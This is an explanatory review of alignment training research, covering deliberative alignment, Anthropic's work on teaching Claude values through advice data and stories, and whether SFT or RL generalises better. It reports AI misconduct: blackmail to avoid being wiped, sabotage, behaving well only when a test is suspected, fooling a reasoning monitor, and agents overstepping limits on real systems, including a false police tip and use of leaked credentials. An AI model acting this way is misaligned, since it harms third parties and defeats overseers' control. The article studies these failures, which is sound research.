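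$$(c, r) \sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s, x) \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(c, r \mid x)$$

where $s$ is the policy, $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the trace and $r$ is the reply. The policy helps to produce the response but is missing during training, so the model can predict a trace that cites the policy only by learning what the policy says. RL follows, with the same reward model scoring the responses.

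The method needs no human-written responses. The model's reasons for refusing stay in its reasoning trace. In OpenAI's example, the model works out what the user wants, recalls the policy and concludes that it should refuse, but the user sees only a one-sentence apology. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT data, since o1 also had the RL stage and was already a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o.

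### Later versions on open models

OpenAI did not release its training data, so other researchers built their own. *STAR-1* (2025) drew on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write policies for eight categories of harm, and matched them to 41,000 prompts. *STAIR* (2025) reproduced the SFT stage on open reasoning models with policies mostly generated by o1-preview. It found that its own three-round training method protected better against jailbreaks.

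*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of data on two models with 14 billion parameters. On six sets of jailbreaks, Qwen3-14B gave safe responses 21% of the time before any safety training. Putting safety rules in the prompt raised this to 84%. SFT on responses written with the rules in view, as in deliberative alignment, raised it to 87% without the rules in the prompt. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples raised it to only 62%, although that set was smaller than the 5,000 safety prompts Wu and colleagues used.

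Wu and colleagues' own method reached 94%. The model writes its own traces, trains on the good ones and repeats the process. Some traces begin with flawed reasoning that would lead to a harmful response, and the model has to notice and correct the flaw. Wu and colleagues leave the flawed part out of the loss, so the model learns to correct such reasoning without learning to produce it. The method is therefore compatible with the evidence that hesitant traces do harm.

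Training on good safety reasoning doesn't fully replace a model's earlier behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six student models on reasoning traces from a range of teacher models. Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not always produce safer students. Qwen2.5-14B also lost about half of its score on general tests after training on traces from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

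When a student gave an unsafe response to a prompt, it often gave safe ones on most of its other tries. The unsafe responses also left its internal state closer to that of the model before training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked, from eight responses, the one for which the two models' states differed most. Attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% across three tests, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge also fell, by 8% and 11%. Choosing responses this way still helped after RL, so RL had not removed the old behaviour either.

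Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, considers deliberative alignment good at teaching a model to follow known rules but alarming as a main alignment strategy. If the rules are wrong, or the model's aims already differ from its developer's, better reasoning could make it more effective at doing the wrong thing. A written policy also can't anticipate every conflict between rules, and a trace that checks a request against prohibited categories gives the model little guidance when none applies.

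## Does explaining values make good conduct carry over to new situations?

Explaining values seems to help good conduct carry over to new situations, based on experiments at Anthropic. Researchers trained a Claude model to give users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas, and it then almost stopped blackmailing and sabotaging people in simulated tests, although the training data contained no such scenes. But the training responses that worked differed from those that didn't in more than the reasons they gave, so the experiments can't show how much the explanations contributed. Later Claude models have also done harm on real systems, in situations that Anthropic's tests had not covered.

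### The blackmail test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training after its Claude 4 models did badly on a set of tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as email. Each test is a honeypot, a fictional scene that gives the agent a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it.

In the best-known scene, the agent's goal is to serve American interests. While reading company email, it learns that a man is about to wipe the agent with the approval of the company's leaders, and that he is having an affair. The agent can threaten to expose him or let the wipe go ahead. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. In one of the other two scenes, the agent has a chance to sabotage research,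 and in the other, to frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data came from ordinary conversations without tools. They argue that in situations this data doesn't cover, the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In the research sabotage test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

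### Training on scenes like the test

The researchers first tried SFT on demonstrations of good conduct in similar scenes. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenes in which an agent could do something harmful, for instance sabotage a competing AI or prevent its own shutdown. They then sampled responses and used a judge model to keep only those in which the agent did not do so. Finetuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these responses, or 30 million tokens, cut the average rate of misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model from Anthropic's RL training worked even less well, probably because that model was also a poor judge of such scenes.

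They then added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote the responses and removed them before training, much as OpenAI does with its policies in deliberative alignment. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, follow established rules, and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. With about 85 million tokens of such data, the rate fell to about 1%.

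Two sample responses illustrate the change. In the first, written without the instructions, staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system that assesses damage to fishing boats. The agent mostly analyses its goals, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the second, written with the instructions, the agent could falsify performance data to avoid an unfair comparison with another system. It lists its obligations, calls the comparison unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels. Both agents behave well and give a reason, but the second devotes more of its response to ethics.

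Training on scenes that closely resemble the test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenes, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenes, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenes.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

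The researchers wanted training data that would improve the test results without looking like the test. In the dataset that worked best, which they call "difficult advice", the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The user faces this dilemma, and the model only gives advice that helps them think it through.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid must get human approval before using any defence that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. Recent attacks have moved faster than the approvals, so the architect asks how far to raise the limit for automated responses. The model declines to name a number, because the decision requires knowledge of the grid and should involve the operations teams, the company's leaders and possibly regulators. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers,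 allowing automatic action only where the effects are small and reversible, and speeding up the approval process.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenes resembling the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of situations.

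The training also changed how the model reasoned during the test. Models that choose blackmail often note that it is ethically doubtful, then argue that a shutdown would end their ability to serve their goal. In a sample from the model trained on advice, the agent considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative, rejects gossiping about the affair to the company's leaders, and accepts the wipe as a legitimate company decision.

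### The six production steps

The advice dataset is based on Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. The researchers produced the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections small enough for separate prompts to address.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
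3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the prompt. They preferred it to the more capable Opus 4, which was more prone to misconduct.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Claude wrote a first response under instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the response to match it as closely as possible.

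The researchers then left out one step at a time. Without the prompt rewriting in step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. Without the final rewrite in step 6, it was 19%, close to the 22% for the model with no extra training. They describe this as a 19-fold difference, which implies that the full method's rate was about 1%, although their introduction says the advice data reduced misconduct to zero.

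Extended thinking was off in all of these datasets, so the rationales were stated reasons, not reasoning traces. The result is more surprising than the evidence on reasoning traces before refusals, because explanations given to one person changed what the model later did in a different role.

### Documents and stories

If explaining values works, a developer might also teach values without conversations. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on articles and stories written by another model. The loss is computed on the document's text, as in pretraining, instead of on an assistant's response.

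To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then drafted documents of each subtype, another copy of Claude revised them, and a final check removed any that conflicted with the constitution. Some documents were neutral about the constitution or critical of it. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

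The researchers also had a base model write stories about AIs that behave as the constitution describes. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests. A later set of about 12,000 stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Adding these to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

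Training on a large set of documents that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Training on advice seems far more efficient, though the figures aren't directly comparable. The document experiments started from base models and measured only blackmail, while the advice experiments started from a finished assistant and averaged three tests.

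Anthropic explains the effect of stories with an account it calls the persona selection model, in which a base model learns many characters from its training text, including the dangerous AIs of science fiction, and later training refines one of them into the assistant. If so, stories about good AIs would give that training a better character to start from. Anthropic is confident that this account describes an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete.

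### Why documents taught the constitution better than chats

The researchers compared formats by converting each set of documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant replied with a lightly reworded version of the document. Training on the original documents led to better recall of the constitution and fewer fabrications about it, but only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about values.

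Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, because it acquired most of its knowledge that way. Conversations mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. Training on an assistant's reply that contains facts new to the model may therefore teach it that assistants make things up. Becker and colleagues' results with unfamiliar claims fit this explanation, but Kutasov and colleagues have not tested it directly.

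A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered more of it gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. But the datasets with more tokens also contained somewhat different mixtures of documents, so memory alone may not account for these improvements. The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, and after SFT on high-quality responses that followed the constitution.

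### Later reinforcement learning

RL can undo what a model learned earlier, so the researchers tested whether these improvements lasted. They ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model, using tasks that target harmless behaviour. Before RL, one version had only general SFT, and the other three had trained on constitutional documents before different kinds of SFT. The versions that started out better aligned remained so, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving well.

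This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose RL tasks that were likely to reduce misconduct. RL on coding or other tasks can reward a model for exploiting flaws in the program that scores its work, which is called reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to do this when training rewards it.

In another experiment, the researchers made Anthropic's RL data more varied. They took simple harmful requests and jailbreaks, left the user's message unchanged, and added descriptions of tools and more complex system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present. Mixing these examples into training still sped up improvement on the honeypot tests.

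The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says this change substantially reduced misconduct, but its detailed results call the improvement small but significant. The researchers changed the system prompts and the tools together, so the tools may not have caused the improvement. A likely explanation is that a model trained only on plain conversations can learn to be careful only in that setting. The experiment used RL, so the same change to SFT data might have a different effect.

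### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their main evidence is the comparison between 15% and 3%, because the agent resisted the temptation in every response in both datasets. In the shorter account, the researchers improved the responses by rewriting them to include deliberation about values. In the longer one, they sampled new responses under instructions that also told the model to be transparent, follow rules and defer to people. The new responses could therefore differ from the originals in what the agent did next, how readily it deferred and how much it wrote, as well as in its reasons.

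The ablation of the final rewrite raises the same problem. Before the rewrite, the responses were already advice about dilemmas, written under instructions to follow the constitution, so they presumably gave reasons too. Yet the model trained on them misbehaved in 19% of tests, so including reasons was evidently not enough. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, changed the advice, or removed bad advice from the first draft.

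A cleaner experiment would keep the advice and remove only the explanation. Kim and Kim did something close to this with refusals, and found that training on the explanation alone made models less likely to refuse harmless requests. Another comparison would replace the explanation with text of the same length unrelated to values. Without such controls, the safest conclusion is that training on responses revised closely against a written account of the intended values worked much better than training on responses selected only for good behaviour.

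Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that giving reasons isn't the only way to improve conduct. They trained the model on examples in which it was instructed to stop at nothing to achieve its goals but behaved well anyway. This reduced misconduct further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even when its instructions encouraged bad behavior.

The advice data was also closer to the test than it first appears. To generate the situations, the researchers told a model they were worried about an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests, asked for relevant principles from the constitution, and built the prompts around those. The power grid example is about keeping people in control of an automated system, which is much the same issue as whether an agent should accept being shut down. The experiment is good evidence that conduct can carry over from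 giving advice to acting as an agent, but weaker evidence that it carries over to moral problems the data doesn't address.

### Character training on open models

Character training aims to give an assistant particular traits and values, and researchers have also tried it outside Anthropic's production models. *Open Character Training* (2025) released a method that starts from a written constitution and uses DPO along with synthetic data in which the model reflects on itself. Adding this introspective data helped. The researchers suspect that it taught nuances of character missing from the constitution, but they didn't test this by varying the data's amount, diversity or source.

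This supports the broader idea that text about a character can shape behaviour in ways that demonstrations alone don't. But the paper is mainly about traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, not about whether an agent resists blackmail. It also used models to classify the results, which it warns could introduce bias and circularity. For instance, a judge model may favour a style that resembles its own. The paper recommends checking the results with human raters and other judge models.

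Anthropic's experiments have a similar weakness, since Claude wrote, revised and filtered the data. Kutasov and colleagues call for replication in other laboratories and warn that the methods may depend on details of Anthropic's models and training that they haven't documented. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models and have no systematic evidence on how the effects change with model size.

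### Simulations and what they can predict

Some critics doubt that simulated misconduct is good evidence of real behaviour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude coached a person to leak information. Maury Shenk, who runs the alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, objected that researchers can set up such scenes to produce a particular outcome. He added that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to describe language models as very dangerous.

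Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog give a different reason for running simulations. They want concrete examples of failures that developers can measure and guard against, such as an agent that alters records, hides a code change, mislabels a transcript or coaches a person to act for it. They found these failures by exploring a wide range of simulated workplaces, after Anthropic had reported progress on the original blackmail test. Shenk's objection still applies to good results as well as bad ones, because if the choice of scene can produce misconduct, it can also produce a perfect score.

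### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects one in a fraction $a$ of runs. Its measured rate of misconduct is then

$$m = a\,m_s + (1-a)\,m_r$$

where $m_s$ is the rate when it suspects a test and $m_r$ is the rate when it believes the situation is real. If it suspects a test 95% of the time and always behaves well when it does, a 20% rate of misconduct in situations it believes are real would appear as a measured rate of only 1%.

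Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5's score is poor evidence that values carry over to new situations. The model had trained on scenes resembling the test. It also often stated that it was being tested in all three scenes, according to its system card (the report Anthropic published with the model), which the developer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

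Claude Opus 4.6 also complied more with safety expectations when it suspected it was being tested, according to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that publishes news. Anthropic called this effect moderate. It argued that better tests, interpretability tools and trial deployments kept test awareness from hiding important problems in the model.

Test awareness could also affect the comparison between datasets. Training on thousands of honeypots may teach a model to recognise honeypots, which would lower its measured misconduct without changing what it does elsewhere. The advice data is less likely to have this effect because its conversations look nothing like the test scenes. That is an advantage of training on data unlike the tests, although researchers would have to confirm it by measuring how often each model suspects a test.

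### Conduct on real systems

Reports from real systems avoid some of these problems, but they aren't controlled experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get past limits in its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact.

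In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, quotes the model's claim to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the US State Department processed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam, and that Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

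The false tip is weak evidence about the advice data, because Anthropic began using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* with Opus 4.5, after Haiku 4.5. But the tip suggests a failure that such data might not prevent. In the advice data, the user presents a difficult choice and asks for help. An agent filling in a web form may never treat the task as an ethical question, so good reasoning about dilemmas would not help unless the model also learned to notice them.

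More serious incidents involved later models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

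Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value, but later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the exercise allowed the attack.

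In an earlier business simulation, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then justified doing it. A model can therefore state a value correctly and fail to act on it. Its reasoning can also make such failures harder to catch. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads reasoning traces, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model argued persuasively that it was in a simulation.

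Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

Nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without the training, so these incidents don't show that it failed. The tests also asked the models to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But its checks before release had not revealed a risk of misconduct this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity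 exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Adding more kinds of alignment task to RL reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after saying they were in a simulation. They were right, so the 30% rate may not predict what they would do on a real system.

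## Does training on one kind of prompt change behaviour on others?

Finetuning on mathematics alone can make a model better at coding, worse at following instructions and more likely to help with harmful requests. Early comparisons suggested that SFT mostly makes a model memorise its training task, while RL teaches skills that carry over to other tasks. More recent experiments found that skills learned through SFT can carry over about as well if the prompts vary, the responses include sound reasoning traces and training lasts long enough. But training on those traces can also weaken a model's refusals, and training on one narrow kind of bad response can make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts.

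### The claim that SFT memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. In a navigation task, the model moved through a city using commands such as "north" and "east" in training, and "left" and "right" in the test.

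Suppose the cards are a queen, a 4, a 3 and a 2. If the queen is worth 10, then 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 = 24. If it is worth 12, the same formula gives 30. A correct answer is then 12 × (4 + 2) ÷ 3 = 24. The arithmetic is no harder, but the model has to use the new rule.

The researchers gave the model some SFT, then compared further SFT with RL. The table shows results under the new rules, which make the test unlike the examples the model trained on (out of distribution). The card game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps.

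| Task under the new rule | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved every score, though only slightly in the card game. Most of the contrast between RL and SFT comes from SFT, which almost eliminated an ability the starting model already had. Chu and colleagues still found the first round of SFT necessary, because it stabilised the format of the model's answers enough for RL to work.

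Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar pattern in more realistic training. Among over 20 open reasoning models they tested, those trained with RL carried their mathematical gains over to other subjects more reliably than those trained with SFT. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then used each method to train the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the reasoning traces, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. For RL, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

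| Average score | Base model | SFT on traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. The last row includes a test of following precise instructions, where the base model scored 69.2%, the SFT model 42.3% and the RL model 70.0%.

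Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Each $\Delta R$ is the average relative change in a group of test scores. On the tests that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT on traces. The plain scores are a better guide than the index, partly because relative changes can exaggerate. Nearly 90% of RL's positive figure comes from a single test of conversational questions, where the base model scored 10% and the RL model 28%. A model trained on responses without long traces lost less on the low-reasoning tests than the model trained on traces, but its index was −250.2 because it had also gained little in mathematics.

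Their explanation is that SFT moves a model further from its starting point. The SFT model's token probabilities did change more than the RL model's. But on the tests that need little reasoning, SFT on traces halved the model's scores while RL raised them, even though a measure of how far the internal states had moved was almost the same for both (38.2 for SFT and 36.9 for RL). The amount of change therefore can't be the whole explanation.

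### Prompts that never vary

A model trained with SFT on the card game may fail under a new rule because the training data gave it no reason to use the rule in the prompt. If every training prompt states that a queen is worth 10, the model can ignore this sentence without increasing its training loss.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They finetuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on Sokoban moves with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then renamed the commands in the test. The finetuned models failed completely. But when the researchers kept the new names in the prompt and scored the answers by the old ones, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but used the old commands despite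 the instructions.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced the four commands in each training prompt with random words, so the model could find the right word only by using the instructions. They also tried adding reasoning traces. The table shows Qwen's success rates. In the second column, the commands were symbols, such as an asterisk for "up", and in the third, the puzzles had a larger grid and a second box.

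| Training | Original commands | New symbols | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands, moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Varied commands, moves only | 91% | 84% | 9% |
| Fixed commands, with traces | 100% | 22% | 28% |
| Varied commands, with traces | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% |

Training on varied commands was enough for new instructions but not for harder puzzles, where traces helped more. In the card game, variety was not enough even for a new rule. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, Qwen solved 6% of games after training on answers alone and 7% after training with varied card values, none above 10. It solved 86% after training on traces and 89% after training on traces with varied values, compared with 80% after RL.

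These results refute the strong form of Chu and colleagues' claim, at least for such puzzles, but they don't show that RL is unnecessary, because the traces came from a Qwen model that the researchers had first trained on each puzzle with RL. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

### Transfer that appears late

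SFT can also do worse in a comparison because training stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, finetuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct response from Qwen3-32B that included a long reasoning trace. After one pass over this data, Qwen3-14B showed much the same pattern that Huan and colleagues had reported. It improved greatly at mathematics, but gained little on some other tests and got worse at following instructions. The researchers then kept training for eight passes.

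The table gives averages over three runs. One pass took 80 steps.

| Test | Before training | 20 steps | 80 steps | 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| Coding | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Instruction following | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

Performance outside mathematics fell sharply, then recovered and ended above where it began. Response length helps explain this. On the instruction-following test, responses averaged 3,700 tokens before training, 28,300 after 20 steps and 3,800 at the end. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses at step 20 must have been cut off. In one example from step 40, the model reached the limit on a geometry problem without giving an answer. At step 640, it tried a second method on the same problem, found an arithmetic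 mistake and corrected it.

Luo and colleagues had seen a similar dip and recovery in mathematics when they increased the number of traces. Ren, Wang and colleagues kept the data fixed, so their result shows that more training on the same examples can also produce the recovery. Repetition worked better than new examples for the same number of steps. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples led to 61.7% on AIME24 and 63.4% on instruction following, compared with 48.0% and 59.8% for one pass over all 20,480. Overly aggressive training, with a doubled learning rate that never declined and 16 passes, still lowered scores across most tests, including mathematics, and made the responses longer again.

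Not every model recovered. Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on coding but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on instruction following. InternLM2.5-20B also ended up worse at following instructions. A developer who finetunes on reasoning alone therefore can't count on longer training to restore other abilities.

Ren, Wang and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, using the same prompts and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the two were about equal on instruction following. But their best RL run reached only 19.7% on AIME24, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% using RL on the same base model with different problems and settings. SFT's advantage may therefore be due more to a weak RL run than to a difference between the methods.

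### What traces, good solutions and a strong model contribute

To find out what was carrying over to other prompts, Ren, Wang and colleagues tested three variations of the training data. The first kept the same problems and final step-by-step solutions but removed the reasoning traces. The second paired the same problems with human-written solutions, which were typically short and sometimes skipped steps. The third replaced the problems with ones from the arithmetic game Countdown and included reasoning traces. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B at the end of training. The chat score comes from a reward model, and higher is better.

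| Training data | AIME24 | Coding | Instruction following | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| Mathematics without traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

The traces accounted for almost all of the gain in competition mathematics and most of the gain in coding. The model trained without them was slightly better at following instructions and clearly better at chat. This fits the evidence from single tasks, where traces help most with problems that take several steps. The datasets had the same number of examples, but the traces added many more tokens, so some of their benefit could come from the extra training text.

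Countdown is the most informative case because it requires almost no mathematical knowledge beyond simple arithmetic. Its traces record trying combinations, backtracking when one fails, and checking the result. Training on these traces improved Qwen3-14B's performance on AIME24 far more than training on real mathematics problems without traces, so the model must have learned a way of working that it could use elsewhere. InternLM2.5-20B barely improved at mathematics after the same training, probably because it knew less mathematics to begin with.

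Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse at nearly everything in the table. Ren, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' low quality. Familiarity could also contribute, since the other solutions came from a larger model in the same family, and models often learn better from text that resembles their own output. Anyone who had tested only the human-written solutions would have wrongly concluded that SFT on mathematics can't help with anything else.

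The student model's strength also mattered. With identical data and settings, Qwen3-14B improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion-parameter versions improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version got slightly worse at mathematics, coding, science and instruction following. On one problem, the smallest model found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens.

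The researchers compared how well the largest and smallest of these students predicted 11 long training responses. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, had its biggest advantages on mathematical terms and on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a change of direction or a check. The smallest had apparently learned much of the local calculation but not when to change its approach. Branching in the teacher's traces can make this problem worse, since it gives the student more changes of direction to copy.

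### Matching the number of responses

RL usually has more responses to learn from than SFT because it samples several for each prompt. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when SFT gets as many responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and 12 other reasoning tests. RL raised the average score on those 12 tests from 33.8 to 43.8.

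SFT began with one correct response per prompt, from either the stronger model Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained version of the student. Training on either source raised mathematics performance to about the level of RL but did not match RL on the other tests. The RL-trained model's responses carried over better to those tests than Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best.

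They then increased the amount of data in stages:

- About 10,000 examples, with one correct response to each problem that the model had solved during RL. This carried over better than the original set of roughly 15,000, perhaps because the extra problems were too hard for the student.
- About 39,000 examples, with as many correct responses to each problem as RL had produced. The model came close to RL on the other tests.
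- About 138,000 examples, matching all the responses RL had used, of which some 98,000 were incorrect. The model did as well as RL or better.

With the largest dataset, the best mixture changed to 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and training on it gave better results than RL on the other tests. The best mixture therefore depends on how much data there is, and 70/30 is not a general rule. A small share from another source may still add something useful.

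Hou and colleagues think the extra responses help by covering rare solution methods. They had a model label the methods in the data, which gave a list of 138, a few very common and many rare. With more responses per problem, more of the rare methods appeared at least 100 times. On two broad exams, the finetuned models also used these methods more often and solved more questions with them. The evidence is a correlation and relies on a model's labels, but it fits the earlier finding that training on many solutions to 500 problems can improve a model as much as training on a few solutions to 16,000.

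They also proved a version of this for a highly simplified model with a single attention layer. Suppose each training question can be solved by $K$ methods, but a new question by only one of them. For large $K$, RL succeeds whichever method the new question needs, because it learns them all equally. SFT succeeds if that method made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training responses, but gets at most half of these questions right if the method's share was $1/K$ or less. If $K$ were 100, these shares would be about 22% and 1%. The theorem shows how uneven data could limit SFT, though a real language model is far more complicated.

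Some of the differences in the experiment probably reflect format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, the model trained with RL scored 45.7%, while the model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so many of the second model's answers were presumably in a form that the scoring program could not read. This failure would still matter to users, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised its training problems.

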